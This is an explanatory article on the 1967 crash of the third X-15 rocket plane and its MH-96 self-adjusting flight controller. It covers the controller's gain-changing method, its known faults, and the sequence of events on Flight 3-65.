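# The 1967 X-15 crash and adaptive flight control without stability proofs

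## Why did engineers want an aircraft controller that adjusts itself?

Adaptive control is the branch of control engineering that deals with controllers that change their own settings while they run. Engineers use it when a machine's behaviour changes a lot in use or isn't known well enough beforehand. The field developed in the 1950s around autopilots for fast aircraft, and one of its most demanding early trials was on the X-15, a rocket-powered research plane that NASA flew jointly with the US Air Force and Navy. The third X-15 carried a self-adjusting controller, the MH-96, made by Minneapolis-Honeywell. On 15 November 1967 that aircraft went into a spin. The pilot, Michael Adams, recovered from the spin but not from the dive that followed, and died when the aircraft broke up. In *X-15 Hypersonic Research Aircraft*, an outline history of the programme, NASA blames "a technical problem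 with the adaptive flight control system". How much of that problem lay in the self-adjustment is disputed.

The same tail movement turns an aircraft sharply in thick air and hardly at all in thin air. Engineers wanted a controller that adjusts itself because settings that suit one will not suit the other.

### Feedback, gain and delay

A feedback controller measures what the aircraft is doing, compares that with what the pilot wants, and moves a control surface to reduce the difference. For example, a roll damper stops unwanted rolling. A gyroscope measures the roll rate, and the controller deflects the tail against the roll in proportion to that rate. The ratio of deflection to roll rate is called the gain. With a gain of 0.2, a roll of 10 degrees per second produces 2 degrees of opposing deflection.

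How much those 2 degrees achieve depends on the control effectiveness, meaning how strongly a given movement of the surface turns the aircraft. Write L for the effectiveness (the angular acceleration that one degree of deflection produces), K for the gain and p for the roll rate. If the correction acted at once, and nothing else damped the roll, then

dp/dt = −L K p

and the roll would die away exponentially, shrinking to about 37% of its size every 1/(LK) seconds. Suppose L is 20 and K is 0.2. The roll then shrinks by that much every quarter of a second. Now let the effectiveness fall tenfold, to 2. With the same gain the process takes two and a half seconds, and the pilot has a sluggish, poorly damped aircraft. To restore the old response the gain must rise tenfold, to 2, because only the product LK matters. Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*,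 give this as the design rule for NASA's adaptive aircraft: gain should vary inversely with effectiveness.

It would be convenient to pick a very high gain and leave it there. What prevents this is delay. The gyroscope, the electronics and the hydraulic actuator that moves the surface all take time, so the tail responds to the roll rate of a moment ago. (Engineers speak of phase lag when they express such a delay as a fraction of one cycle of an oscillation.) During part of each swing the late correction pushes the aircraft the way it is already rolling. If the whole delay is a fixed time τ, the equation becomes

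dp/dt = −L K p(t − τ)

and its solutions change character at LKτ = π/2. Below that value an oscillation dies out and above it an oscillation grows. Exactly at that value the helpful and the harmful pushes cancel, and the aircraft rocks steadily with a period of 4τ. The gain at this border is the critical gain:

K_critical = π / (2 L τ)

A delay of one sixteenth of a second gives a rocking of four cycles per second. The critical gain is then about 1.3 in thick air, where L is 20, and about 13 in thin air, where L is 2. The gain of 2 that the aircraft needs in thin air is therefore safe there but would make it oscillate in thick air. A real control loop has more complicated lags than one fixed delay, but the conflict is the same.

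In theory, an oscillation above the critical gain grows forever, but an aircraft's actuators can move a control surface only so far and so fast. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the X-15's surface actuators had a rate limit of 26 degrees per second. A surface swinging four times a second reaches that limit when it travels just over one degree each way. If the controller commands a larger swing, the surface falls behind, which adds still more lag. According to Thompson and Welsh, the oscillation grows until the actuators reach their rate limit, then settles into a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation whose size is set by the actuators' limits.

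A small limit cycle can go unnoticed, but a large one uses up most of the actuator's speed and leaves little for steering. NASA's engineers had seen rate limiting degrade control in the X-15 simulator even without a limit cycle. The simulated aircraft followed a small roll command closely, but a large one drove the surfaces to their rate limit, and the aircraft's response was then far from what the pilot had commanded. The X-15 was vulnerable to this because the same pair of tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, so a large enough pitch demand could take away roll control too.

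### The X-15 and dynamic pressure

Control effectiveness depends above all on dynamic pressure, the pressure of the oncoming air. It equals half the air density times the square of the speed:

q = ½ρV²

Dynamic pressure quadruples when speed doubles and halves when air density halves. The load on the structure also depends on it, so at high dynamic pressure an aircraft's controls are powerful and misusing them can more easily overload the structure.

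North American Aviation built three X-15s, which made 199 flights between June 1959 and October 1968. A B-52 bomber carried the aircraft to about 45,000 feet and released it at more than 500 miles per hour. Each flight lasted 8 to 12 minutes. The rocket engine burned for 80 to 120 seconds, and the rest of the flight was unpowered, ending in a landing on a dry lakebed at about 200 miles per hour. On some flights the pilot levelled off and went for speed, reaching a record 4,520 miles per hour. On others the pilot climbed steeply and coasted over the top of an arc above nearly all of the atmosphere. The highest arc reached 354,200 feet, or 108 kilometres. At such heights the air was too thin for the tail to have much effect, so the pilot turned the aircraft with reaction controls, which were small hydrogen peroxide rockets in the nose and wings.

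Over the flights of the third X-15 with its adaptive controller, NASA recorded dynamic pressures from practically zero to about 1,889 pounds per square foot. For comparison, the conditions at release from the B-52 work out at roughly 140. Both extremes follow from the formula. At the top of an arc the aircraft moved at thousands of feet per second, but the density was so low that the product came to almost nothing. On the way down it kept most of its speed while the air thickened, roughly tenfold for every 50,000 feet. An aircraft that falls freely from 290,000 feet to 150,000 is by then descending at about 3,000 feet per second, and covers the next 50,000 feet in some 17 seconds. The tenfold change in the example above is therefore quite realistic, and a controller on the X-15 had seconds in which to deal with it. (Effectiveness also varies with Mach number, so it does not follow dynamic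 pressure exactly.)

### Fixed, scheduled or self-adjusting gains

A designer in the late 1950s could still use a single fixed gain, but it had to stay below the critical value for the densest, fastest airflow, so damping was weak in all other conditions. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) attributes the interest in adaptation to the fact that constant gains could confine a high-performance aircraft to a small part of its possible range of speeds and altitudes.

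Fixed gains performed better in flight than that argument would suggest. The other two X-15s flew with a conventional fixed-gain system, and Thompson and Welsh compared pilots' ratings of the two designs from launch to landing. The ratings differed little, except where dynamic pressure was low. Elsewhere both systems damped oscillations so well that pilots could not tell which was better. The adaptive aircraft had an advantage in re-entry. Its high gain in thin air removed most of the oscillations before the air loads built up, while the fixed-gain aircraft was often still oscillating when it reached thick air, where the frequency changed too fast for a pilot to damp the motion by hand. The case for a changing gain was therefore strong for vehicles returning from the edge of space, but fairly weak for ordinary flight.

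Most supersonic aircraft in service already had controllers whose gains changed in flight, a method called gain scheduling. Instruments measured air data such as speed and altitude, and the controller set its gain from a relation the designer had worked out in advance. *Self-Adaptive Flight-Control Studies Applicable to Dyna-Soar*, a paper by First Lieutenant Philip Gregory from the Air Force's own research effort, lists the drawbacks. The designer needed accurate figures for the aircraft's behaviour over its whole range of flight conditions, and instruments that worked in all of them. The calculations were long and flight tests had to confirm them. If somebody later enlarged the tail, much of this work had to be done again.

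Schuler, Chalk and Schelhorn (1961) describe this problem in *Application and Evaluation of Certain Adaptive Control Techniques in Advanced Flight Vehicles*, a Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory study for the Air Force. The designer often could not get enough data until after the flight tests, but the aircraft needed its controller to make those flights. The problem was acute for Dyna-Soar, the orbital glider that the Air Force was planning, because Gregory wanted it to perform satisfactorily on its first flight and it would pass through regions where no air data were available. The lack of air data was a real concern, since X-15 pilots used the ordinary pressure-based readings of speed and altitude only below Mach 2 and 80,000 feet.

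A ballistic missile's flight follows a known timetable, so its designer can schedule gain changes by time instead of by instrument readings. But the designer must still leave a margin because the missile's exact behaviour is uncertain, and a piloted glider has no such timetable. Gregory's more basic complaint about both kinds of schedule is that nothing in the controller checks whether the gain it has just selected suits the vehicle.

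Self-adjustment was meant to supply that check. Gregory defined a self-adaptive controller as one that changes its parameters through an internal process of measurement, evaluation and adjustment. It bases these changes on the response of the aircraft and its controls, without considering the state of the air. Gregory also expected the gain to rise to make up the loss if a hydraulic servo weakened with wear or one of two parallel channels failed. Gregory thought it would be simple to build an autopilot for an aircraft that responded the same way everywhere, which would free the pilot for navigation and the military mission.

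Schuler and colleagues, whose project Gregory administered, were more guarded. They argued that a designer who knows an aircraft completely can compute the control movements for any desired response in advance, with no feedback or adaptation and, in theory, no error. If the designer knows nothing about the aircraft, the controller has to learn everything from responses that have already happened, so some error always remains. A designer thus accepts adaptation, and the error that comes with it, for lack of knowledge. Where good knowledge exists, they warned, making a system adaptive "may be actually undesirable".

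### The Air Force programme, 1956 to 1959

In 1956 engineers at the Air Force's Flight Control Laboratory, at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio, concluded from their own studies that a self-adaptive flight controller was feasible. According to NASA's (2015) history of the X-15, the Air Force awarded study contracts in 1957, which led to flight trials on F-94 Starfire jets by two groups, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Minneapolis-Honeywell. When the government money ran out, Honeywell paid for further flights on a faster jet, the F-101A Voodoo. The Air Force later gave these flights some support, and the future astronaut Virgil Grissom flew several of them.

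Gregory wrote that Air Force pilots rated the F-101 system excellent, that the aircraft responded alike in all flight conditions, and that the pilots could not detect the small limit cycle on which the method relied. In one recording, the limit cycle was about as large as the electrical noise and was recognizable only by its frequency of four cycles per second. This account comes from the programme's own manager, though. By 1958 the laboratory was satisfied that the technique was practical, but it knew that test aircraft such as the F-101 covered too narrow a range of conditions to show what the technique could do where it mattered most.

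On 13 and 14 January 1959 the laboratory held a symposium on the subject. Gregory (1959) edited the 470-page record, *Proceedings Of The Self Adaptive Flight Control Systems Symposium*, which includes presentations from MIT, Honeywell, General Electric and several smaller firms. Its abstract ends with the curious claim that flight controllers already in service had a self-adaptive capability, probably partly because people used the term "self-adaptive" loosely. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe many definitions from these years, which differed on what adapted, in response to what, and how fast.

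The Air Force chose the X-15 for a harder test. Gregory's comparison of the two vehicles had shown that during re-entry the X-15's dynamic pressure would change faster and over a wider range than Dyna-Soar's, so a controller that worked on the X-15 should also work on Dyna-Soar. The Air Force invited bids in late 1958 and gave Honeywell the contract in June 1959.

### Oscillation or error

Honeywell and MIT had both flown "adaptive" controllers on the F-94, but the name covers two quite different methods.

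Honeywell's controller raised its gain until a slight oscillation appeared, then held it there. This works because, for a given delay, the critical gain times the effectiveness is constant. A controller that stays at the edge of oscillation therefore raises its gain tenfold when effectiveness falls tenfold, without having to measure the effectiveness or anything about the air.

The MIT group started with a reference model, a formula for the response the designer wants. Their 1958 rule, later called the MIT rule, compares the real response with the model's and follows the gradient of the squared error to move each parameter in the direction that reduces it.

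Suppose the control surfaces become less effective while the pilot holds the stick still in smooth air. Under Honeywell's method, the small oscillation in the servo fades and the gain rises, even though there is no error in the aircraft's motion. Under the MIT rule, the gain changes only after a command or a gust makes the aircraft respond differently from the model, because the rule acts on that difference.

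People confuse Honeywell's gain changer with the MIT rule partly because the MH-96 also contained a reference model. According to NASA's account, the difference between the model's roll or pitch rate and the aircraft's drove the control surfaces, while the size of the oscillation set the gain. The two methods can therefore go wrong for different reasons. Honeywell's gain changer could settle on a wrong gain whenever something hid or imitated the oscillation, as turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's stick movements sometimes did. The MIT rule did not rely on an oscillation, but it could make the system unstable when there was too much lag between measuring the error and adjusting the parameters.

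## How did the MH-96 set its own gain?

The stick in the third X-15 moved the tail directly through cables and linkages, as in the other two aircraft. It also sent an electrical signal to the MH-96, which treated the stick's position as a demand for a certain rate of pitch or roll, a method called rate command. The controller received no electrical signal from the pilot for yaw.

### From the stick to the tail

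The demand first passed through the reference model. NASA describes the models as first-order lags, the simplest kind of gradual response. For roll, if p_c is the rate that the pilot demands and p_m the rate that the model gives,

T dp_m/dt = p_c − p_m

where T is one third of a second. (The pitch model had the same form, with T equal to half a second.) After a sudden movement of the stick, the model's roll rate reaches 63% of the demand in a third of a second and 95% in one second.

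A gyroscope measured the aircraft's actual roll rate, p. The controller subtracted p from p_m to get the error, multiplied the error by the variable gain K and passed the result to a servo, a small hydraulic device that added its own movement to the pilot's. The combined movement controlled the large actuators that turned the tail surfaces. A lead network, a circuit that responds to how fast the error is changing, made up for some of the lag in the rest of the loop.

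Without the delays, and with nothing else turning the aircraft, the loop obeys

dp/dt = L K (p_m − p)

where L is the control effectiveness, as before. The aircraft then trails the model by about 1/(LK) seconds. Honeywell designed the loop to follow movements three to five times faster than the model could, which in roll means an LK of 9 to 15 and a trailing time of about a tenth of a second. Suppose the effectiveness now halves and the gain stays where it was. The aircraft trails by two tenths of a second instead of one, behind a model that itself takes a third of a second to respond, and a pilot would hardly notice. So the gain had to be high but did not have to be exact, which helps to explain how a gain changer that was often wrong could still satisfy the pilots.

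This error moved the tail but, unlike the error in the MIT rule, had no part in setting K.

### The gain changer

As the gain of a loop rises, one part of the loop must start to oscillate before the others. Honeywell chose its filters and lead network so that the hydraulic servo would oscillate first, at a known frequency. According to Thompson and Welsh, the gain changer measured this oscillation by passing the servo's signal through a band-pass filter, which removed everything except frequencies close to the expected one. A rectifier turned the remaining alternating signal into a steady voltage proportional to its size. A circuit then compared this voltage with a fixed reference, and the difference drove a motor that changed the gain.

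In a computer reconstruction of 2008, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, write the comparison as

y = |G δ| − k

Here δ is the controller's output, G the band-pass filter and k the fixed reference. When y is positive, the oscillation is too large and the gain falls. When y is negative, the gain rises. If there is no oscillation at all, y equals −k, and the gain creeps upward until the servo begins to tremble. It settles where the size of the trembling equals k. (The adaptive controller planned for the Space Launch System rocket borrows concepts from the X-15's, according to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*.)

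The reconstruction centres the filter on 0.5 cycles per second, which is probably too low for the real aircraft. NASA's technical account gives no number, but it places the limit cycle above the aircraft's natural frequency and below the lowest frequency at which the structure vibrates. To be three to five times faster than the model, the loop has to keep up with about 1.0 to 1.6 cycles per second in pitch and 1.4 to 2.4 in roll, and it ought to reach the verge of oscillation at a higher frequency still. Gregory recorded that Honeywell's earlier system on the F-101 oscillated at four cycles per second. The figure of 0.5 may come from the X-15's last flight, when the tail surfaces swept back and forth through 20 degrees at 26 degrees per second, or about 0.65 cycles per second. But that was a huge oscillation with the actuators at their rate limit, whereas the filter had to pick out a small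 tremor.

### Switching the rockets on and off

A gain near its maximum normally meant that the air was too thin for the tail to do much, so the MH-96 used the gain to arm and disarm the reaction-control rockets. It armed them when the average gain reached 90% of the maximum and disarmed them, to save propellant, when the average fell to 60%. Engineers chose these two levels from flight experience. While the rockets were armed, the pilot controlled them with the same stick that moved the tail. The pilot could also override the switching, or control the rockets manually with a separate left-hand stick.

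*Summary of High-Altitude and Entry Flight Control Experience with the X-15 Airplane* (Holleman, 1966) shows why pilots might prefer the automatic arrangement. The rockets gave more control than the tail at dynamic pressures below about 10 pounds per square foot. Moving the manual stick produced an angular acceleration, so the pilot had to start each rotation and then stop it. On a flight to 217,000 feet, a pilot using the manual stick overshot a requested five-degree change in angle of attack (the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air). On a flight to 223,700 feet with rate command, another pilot reached and held the requested re-entry angle and used much less propellant. Both pilots rated the task as generally satisfactory.

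The MH-96's weak point was that it used gain as a sign of thin air. On the simulator, a sharp stick movement at high altitude could lower the gain enough to turn the rockets off until the gain recovered. Engineers added a filter and a limiter that kept most of the pilot's large, slow signals from reaching the gain changer. They also changed the switching logic to allow for brief dips. But if anything else held the gain down for longer, the rockets shut off at an altitude where the tail was useless. They stayed off until the gain had climbed back to 90%, and no instrument showed the pilot that they were off.

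### Faults found before flight

The simulator that exposed this problem included a full-size working copy of the X-15's control system, from the cockpit to the actuators. Honeywell's method had already flown on the F-101, but several new faults appeared when engineers connected a laboratory version of the MH-96 to this equipment.

The X-15 had much more lost motion, or slack in its mechanical linkages, than the F-101. The slack absorbed small servo movements before they reached the tail, so for small signals the loop was open and could not oscillate, however high the gain. As the air thickened during a re-entry, the tail became more powerful but the gain stayed at its maximum, which ended up well above the critical value. When some disturbance then took up the slack, the loop closed and the controls shook. The servos moved faster than the surface actuators could follow, so the linkages passed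 the excess movement back to the pilot's stick.

Engineers put flow restrictors in the servos to bring their top speed closer to the actuators' 26 degrees per second. They also made the gain changer cut the gain quickly, before the shaking grew large enough for the pilot to feel. Together, these changes almost eliminated the shaking of the stick. But the slack remained, and it kept delaying the fall in gain during real re-entries.

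The trim system caused a smaller problem. The servo could move the tail surfaces only about 15 degrees either side of a trim position, so a slower mechanism shifted that position to give the controller the tail's full range. At high altitude this mechanism oscillated and made the stick wander, so engineers slowed it down.

Structural resonance was much harder to deal with. Shortly before the MH-96 was due to fly, the tail surfaces of an X-15 with the ordinary fixed-gain system began to vibrate, and the control system was reinforcing the vibration. The MH-96 had far higher gains and would have made this worse. The usual remedy is a notch filter, which blocks a narrow band of frequencies around the vibration. The MH-96 needed an extremely deep one, which added a lot of lag at lower frequencies. The lag lowered the critical gain, and limit cycles appeared. A shallower filter reduced the lag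 but let through more of the structural vibration. Engineers found an acceptable compromise only after they had lowered both the maximum and the minimum gain. The range within which the MH-96 could adapt therefore depended partly on the flexing of the tail, as well as on the aerodynamics it was supposed to follow.

Rate limiting remained a problem. NASA's engineers knew early in the development that, at high gain, the servos could still command the surface actuators to move faster than their maximum speed.

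### Sixty-five flights

The third X-15 first flew with the MH-96 on 20 December 1961. Seven flights served as acceptance tests, and nine pilots then made 58 more. NASA was mostly using the aircraft for other research, and nobody seriously tried to tune the controller or find its limits.

Recordings of gain against control effectiveness show that the gain varied above and below the critical value. It was often below it in turbulence or during heavy stick movement, and above it during re-entry. NASA concluded that the system usually operated away from critical gain. Thompson and Welsh call this "the rule rather than the exception" and add that only the extremes mattered.

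Pilots rated the adaptive and fixed-gain aircraft so alike because both damped oscillations quickly. At a damping ratio of 0.3, each swing of an oscillation is about 14% as large as the one before, and at 0.5 it is about 3%. The fixed-gain aircraft's ratio varied but stayed above 0.3 at ordinary dynamic pressures, while the MH-96 was designed to hold a constant 0.5. Both felt "deadbeat" to a pilot, meaning that the motion seemed to stop at once. Pilots, who simply moved the stick until they got the response they wanted, therefore hardly noticed the constant damping that the designers had worked for.

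Re-entry was the exception, because the MH-96 damped the aircraft's motion earlier. A pilot's assessment appended to NASA's report calls the adaptive aircraft "vastly superior" in ballistic flight and re-entry, but reports no clear difference during the climb or after re-entry. Holleman is less enthusiastic, reporting that in flights that peaked between 200,000 and 354,200 feet, pilots performed about equally well with all the types of reaction control and rated re-entry satisfactory with each. Both accounts can be right if the MH-96 mainly made a manageable task less tiring. The pilot's assessment supports this by naming reduced workload as the system's true advantage.

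Adaptation deserves only part of the credit. The gain changer produced the high gain in thin air, but the pilot also praised the rate command, the well-designed side stick and the attitude hold, which kept the aircraft pointing in a set direction. Thompson and Welsh observe that a fixed-gain system could also have offered hold modes and rate command.

Rate command also caused most of the pilots' complaints. An ordinary aircraft lowers its nose as it slows down, and the pilot pulls back on the stick to hold it up. The MH-96 held the nose where it was. In a landing, the pilot levelled off and then had to push the stick abruptly forward to stop the aircraft from climbing again, which felt unnatural. Pilots began trimming the nose down beforehand so that they would have to pull back instead. Thompson and Welsh say that confidence usually grew with experience, but that some pilots "have been 'bitten'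 by the system" and distrusted it again.

NASA also lists tolerance of changes to the aircraft among the confirmed advantages, but the evidence is mixed. The original MH-96 had two cross-connections, one from yaw rate to the roll controls and another from sideways acceleration to the rudder. They compensated for a troublesome effect of the lower tail fin at high angles of attack. They added little near the critical gain, but engineers thought they would be needed if the gain fell far below it. When NASA decided in 1962 to fly without the lower fin, simulator tests showed that the connections tended to destabilize the aircraft without it, so engineers removed them. NASA admits that this counted against the claim of tolerance. Engineers later reconnected the rudder link for several flights and found no measurable effect, which NASA counts in the claim's favour.

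Other changes caused no trouble. One tail surface flew with an experimental heat-resistant coating that made it an inch thicker than the other. On the simulator, engineers altered the aircraft's natural stability until nobody could fly it unaided, and the MH-96 still gave acceptable handling. But that result applied when the gain was close to critical, and in flight it usually was not.

The electronics proved reliable. Each axis had two parallel channels, and one could fail with little loss of performance. Interlocks stopped a faulty gain changer from driving the gain too high. In 65 flights, two persistent failures affected performance, and a pilot noticed one of them. Technicians found eight more failed components on the ground. Using models, NASA predicted 200 hours between failures for the MH-96 and 100 for the fixed-gain system. But the 65 flights, at about 12 minutes each, total only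 13 hours of free flight, which is too little to test that prediction.

### Noise and low gain

The band-pass filter passed any signal in the band where the servo oscillates, whatever its source. Turbulence, structural vibration, electrical interference and quick stick movements all contain some energy in that band. The gain changer responded to that energy as it would to a servo oscillation, by turning the gain down.

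Errors that noise caused in the gain changer did little harm in the atmosphere, because fixed-gain channels ran in parallel with the adaptive ones and set a minimum gain. At that minimum, the aircraft flew roughly like an ordinary fixed-gain one. NASA judged the minimum high enough for satisfactory flying throughout the aircraft's range, and it was still below the critical gain at dynamic pressures up to 1,600 pounds per square foot.

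High altitude was different because of the link to the reaction controls. In one case NASA recorded, electrical noise lowered the gains so far that the blended controls worked very badly, and the pilot switched to the manual rockets. During the last flight, an electrical disturbance also lowered the gains and kept the automatic rockets off for most of the time above the atmosphere.

### Large commands and high gain

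The opposite mistake was more dangerous. The MH-96's electronics could carry signals only up to a fixed limit, and a large, steady error held the signal at that limit. The signal then could not carry any small oscillation on top of the error. Nothing got through the band-pass filter, so the gain changer raised the gain, as it would have if the loop were quiet.

This tended to reinforce itself. The signal was the gain multiplied by the error, so at a higher gain a smaller error was enough to reach the limit. NASA notes that at maximum gain even small inputs could saturate the electronics. By then the gain could be far above its critical value. The servo loop then became unstable and went into a large limit cycle.

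The way Honeywell installed the system made saturation more likely. The stick still moved the tail through the old linkages, so a pilot could command more than the electronics could handle. Thompson and Welsh suggest a purely electrical stick as the obvious remedy, though not always a practical one. Because pitch and roll shared the tail surfaces, an oscillation in pitch could also take away roll control.

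NASA reports that the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll in this way on two flights. On one of them, the pilot made what NASA calls a "rather modest" pitch command, with some roll at the same time. The pitch gain was already at its maximum, far above the critical value for the conditions. The servo hit its rate limit, the extra lag weakened the pitch damping, and the roll axis became unstable. The pitch and roll rates both went off the recorder's scale. In both incidents, according to NASA, large steady or slow signals had hidden the oscillation from the gain changer.

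NASA describes these two incidents together, then says that the same problem occurred on the last flight after the aircraft came out of its spin. It does not say whether the last flight is one of the two. The phrase "for a short period of time" fits an aircraft that recovered, which suggests two earlier incidents and three in all. Either way, the gain changer had failed like this on at least one flight before the accident. Yet NASA says that the only functional change to the MH-96 during the whole flight programme was the removal of the two cross-connections before the tenth flight, so the gain changer on the last flight still worked in the way that had already let the gain run too high.

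## What happened on Flight 3-65?

Flight 3-65 was the third X-15's 65th flight and Michael Adams's seventh in an X-15. Adams, an Air Force major, had practised it for about 23 hours in the simulator. The plan was to climb to about 250,000 feet and run a full schedule of experiments. *X-15 Operations Flight Report* (Capasso, 1967) lists eight purposes, from testing a guidance display to collecting micrometeorites. Another was to measure the shape of the shock wave at the right wingtip, using a motor-driven probe in the pod there. Technicians had made the probe operational for this flight.

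### Electrical noise

The B-52 released the X-15 at 10:30:07 a.m., 45,000 feet above Delamar Dry Lake in Nevada. (Most of the times here come from *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, a set of slides by Barshi, Statler and Orr, three of the four people who reviewed the accident for NASA in 2014.) Adams lit the rocket engine and climbed steeply, and everything worked for one minute.

At 10:31:07, at about 90,000 feet, current began to arc, or jump through the air, between parts of the probe's motor drive. The motor contained a high-voltage component, and thin air generally starts to conduct at a lower voltage than dense air. According to NASA's summary of the 2014 review, the probe had flown before without trouble, but only at lower altitudes. The arcing lasted until 10:33:53 and disturbed electrical systems throughout the aircraft. Noise appeared at once in every channel of data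 that the X-15 sent to the ground.

At 10:31:28, just after the engine shut down, Adams reported two malfunction lights for the inertial system, which worked out the aircraft's attitude, speed and height from gyroscopes and accelerometers. Six seconds later, with the lights still on, he switched his readings of speed, height and airflow angles to that system.

The noise did the most harm through its effect on the gains. The gain changer responded to the noise as it would to a servo oscillation and lowered the gains, which disarmed the automatic reaction controls. The noise also slowed the gains' return to the level that would re-arm the controls, so the rockets were off for nearly all the time the aircraft was above the atmosphere.

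No instrument showed Adams when the rockets were off, and Thompson and Welsh explain why he would not have felt it either. When the rockets first shut off, there was still enough air for the tail to work. After that, each time he was due to manoeuvre, the rockets happened to have just re-armed, so the aircraft responded.

At 10:32:28 Adams radioed that he had lost the pitch and roll dampers. The noise had disengaged their servos, and he re-engaged them within about five seconds. *Breaking the Mishap Chain* (Merlin, Bendrick and Holland, 2012) describes an MH-96 that kept shutting itself off and left Adams to fly manually. This is hard to reconcile with the other records. Capasso mentions one trip-out and reset, and the MH-96 was certainly engaged two minutes later, when it drove the tail into a limit cycle.

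### The drift in heading

Between 10:31:40 and 10:32:00 Adams rocked the wings so that an ultraviolet instrument could sweep across the horizon. The plan called for ten degrees of bank each way, but he overshot that by a factor of two or three. By the end of the manoeuvre the nose had begun to drift slowly to the right. (Some accounts say left, but NASA's documents agree on right.)

The air was too thin for the tail to swing the nose back into the airflow, as it would have at lower altitude, and the rockets that should have stopped the drift were mostly off. When the aircraft reached its peak of 266,000 feet, about three minutes after launch, the nose pointed 15 degrees to the right of the flight path.

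Adams began a precise attitude-tracking task at 10:32:50. At 10:33:05 he switched to the left-hand stick, which controlled the manual rockets, apparently because he noticed the aircraft was not responding properly. This gave him working controls again, but he used them to turn the nose further away.

Adams's main instrument was a ball that rotated to show the aircraft's attitude, with a horizontal and a vertical bar in front of it. Normally the vertical bar showed sideslip, the angle by which the nose points to one side of the oncoming air, and the pilot corrected it by yawing towards the bar. Sideslip readings were unreliable in very thin air, so at high altitude pilots usually switched the bar to show heading error, according to NASA's technical account. They still corrected this error by yawing. Late in the programme, engineers added a precision mode that used the bars to point experiments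 accurately. In this mode, which Adams had selected at 10:31:34, the vertical bar showed bank error, and the pilot corrected it by rolling.

Adams's movements of the left-hand stick are consistent with his misreading bank as sideslip. Johnny Armstrong and Jack Kolf, two engineers who matched film from the cockpit camera against the flight data, found that his inputs would have reduced the sideslip if the bar had been showing sideslip. A pilot normally stops correcting once the displayed error is gone, but yawing does not remove a bank error, so Adams had no cue from the bar to stop. Merlin and colleagues add that the bar happened to move as if it were responding to him, which would have hidden the mistake.

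The two faults made each other worse. Thompson and Welsh point out that the automatic rockets would have resisted the turn Adams was commanding by accident if they had been armed. Within about 30 seconds, the X-15's nose was at a right angle to its flight path.

Merlin and colleagues attribute the misreading to a missed step. The checklist told the pilot to return the bar to sideslip after rocking the wings, and Adams apparently did not. But in Barshi and colleagues' timeline, he was still attempting the tracking task when he took the left-hand stick. That task presumably needed the precision mode. If so, the bar was in the right mode when the trouble began, and Adams read it as sideslip because that was what it had shown for most of his training. Either way, the instrument itself did not show which mode it was in. The panel had an indicator light for the precision mode, but Adams would have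 had to look for it.

### What the control room could see

Nobody on the ground saw the turn, because the control room had no display of heading. It received angle of attack and sideslip readings from the sensor in the aircraft's nose, and both began to wander near the peak of the flight. The controllers knew this sensor was unreliable above 250,000 feet, so the wandering did not worry them.

Pete Knight, another X-15 pilot, was speaking to Adams from the control room. At 10:32:43 he told Adams he was "right on the heading", and at 10:33:25 that he was a little high but in "real good shape". Knight was presumably judging by the aircraft's radar track, which did not show its attitude, because above the atmosphere an aircraft follows the same arc whichever way its nose points.

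Ground controllers did have other signs of trouble. The transmitted data had been erratic since 10:31:07, and one controller noticed that its heights and speeds disagreed with the radar. During the wing-rocking, another saw the servos moving more than usual and told Knight that Adams was having a control problem. Knight had acknowledged the malfunction lights and the loss of the dampers, but no one warned Adams.

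### The spin and the break-up

At 10:33:39 Adams said that the aircraft seemed "squirrelly". *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) reports that it was falling sideways into thickening air and went out of control at about 230,000 feet and nearly five times the speed of sound. At 10:34:01 Adams radioed, "I'm in a spin." The next transmission from the ground, two seconds later, was about retracting an experiment and turning on a camera. NASA's history of the programme says the spin started at 130,000 feet, but that is probably a mistake, since the aircraft could not have fallen that far until about half a minute after Adams reported the spin.

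Engineers knew very little about how an X-15 would spin at such speeds and had no recovery procedure. For most of the spin, Adams used both the tail and the manual rockets to oppose the rotation. The automatic rockets, which had re-armed as the gains rose, also fired almost continuously against it.

About ten seconds into the spin, the aircraft lost its yaw damping. The MH-96 had a circuit to detect gyroscope failure, and it treated any yaw rate above 20 degrees per second as a sign of failure. The aircraft was making three turns in roughly half a minute, or about 36 degrees per second, so the circuit disconnected a working gyroscope, again with no indication to the pilot. The designers evidently had not expected an X-15 to turn that fast in flight.

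At 10:34:30 the aircraft came out of the spin at about 120,000 feet, upside down and diving at 45 degrees. Thompson and Welsh attribute the recovery to some combination of the controls and the aircraft's stability, while NASA's history attributes it mostly to the weathervane effect. For a few seconds it seemed that Adams might be able to pull out of the dive.

All the gains were now at their maximum, because the large commands and fast rotation of the spin had masked the servo oscillation. Maximum gain suited near-vacuum, but the aircraft was descending into thicker air. Dynamic pressure rose from about 140 pounds per square foot when the spin ended to 1,300 before the aircraft broke up less than half a minute later. To compensate for that rise, the gain should have fallen to roughly a ninth of its value in the same time.

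The pitch gain did not come down, and at 10:34:37 the tail went into a limit cycle at its rate limit, which left Adams with no effective control in pitch or roll. Thompson and Welsh say that commands from either the pilot or the MH-96 started it. The aircraft pitched up and down more and more violently, reaching at least 12 g vertically and 8 g sideways. Adams was probably unconscious by then. He did not eject, and at that speed and height the ejection seat would have given him almost no chance of surviving.

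The X-15 began to break up at 10:34:54, 4 minutes and 47 seconds after launch. Accounts of a flight longer than ten minutes conflict with NASA's times. NASA's history puts the final break-up about three seconds later, at roughly 62,000 feet and 3,800 feet per second. Other accounts give 60,000 or 65,000 feet. Barshi and colleagues say the largest pieces hit the ground at 10:34:58, which cannot be right, because even a vertical fall at that speed would have taken another 16 seconds.

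### The accident board of 1968

NASA and the Air Force set up a joint board under Donald Bellman of NASA, which reported after two months. The cockpit camera's film was important to the investigation, but when searchers found the camera soon after the crash, its film cassette was missing. Engineers reasoned that the wind had blown the lighter cassette north, and a search party found it in that direction on 29 November.

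The board concluded that the cockpit instruments had worked and that Adams had misread them. This error, along with distraction and possibly vertigo, had led him to let the heading drift. The electrical disturbance had made the MH-96 less effective and added to his workload. According to NASA's history, the board held that the MH-96 then caused the break-up.

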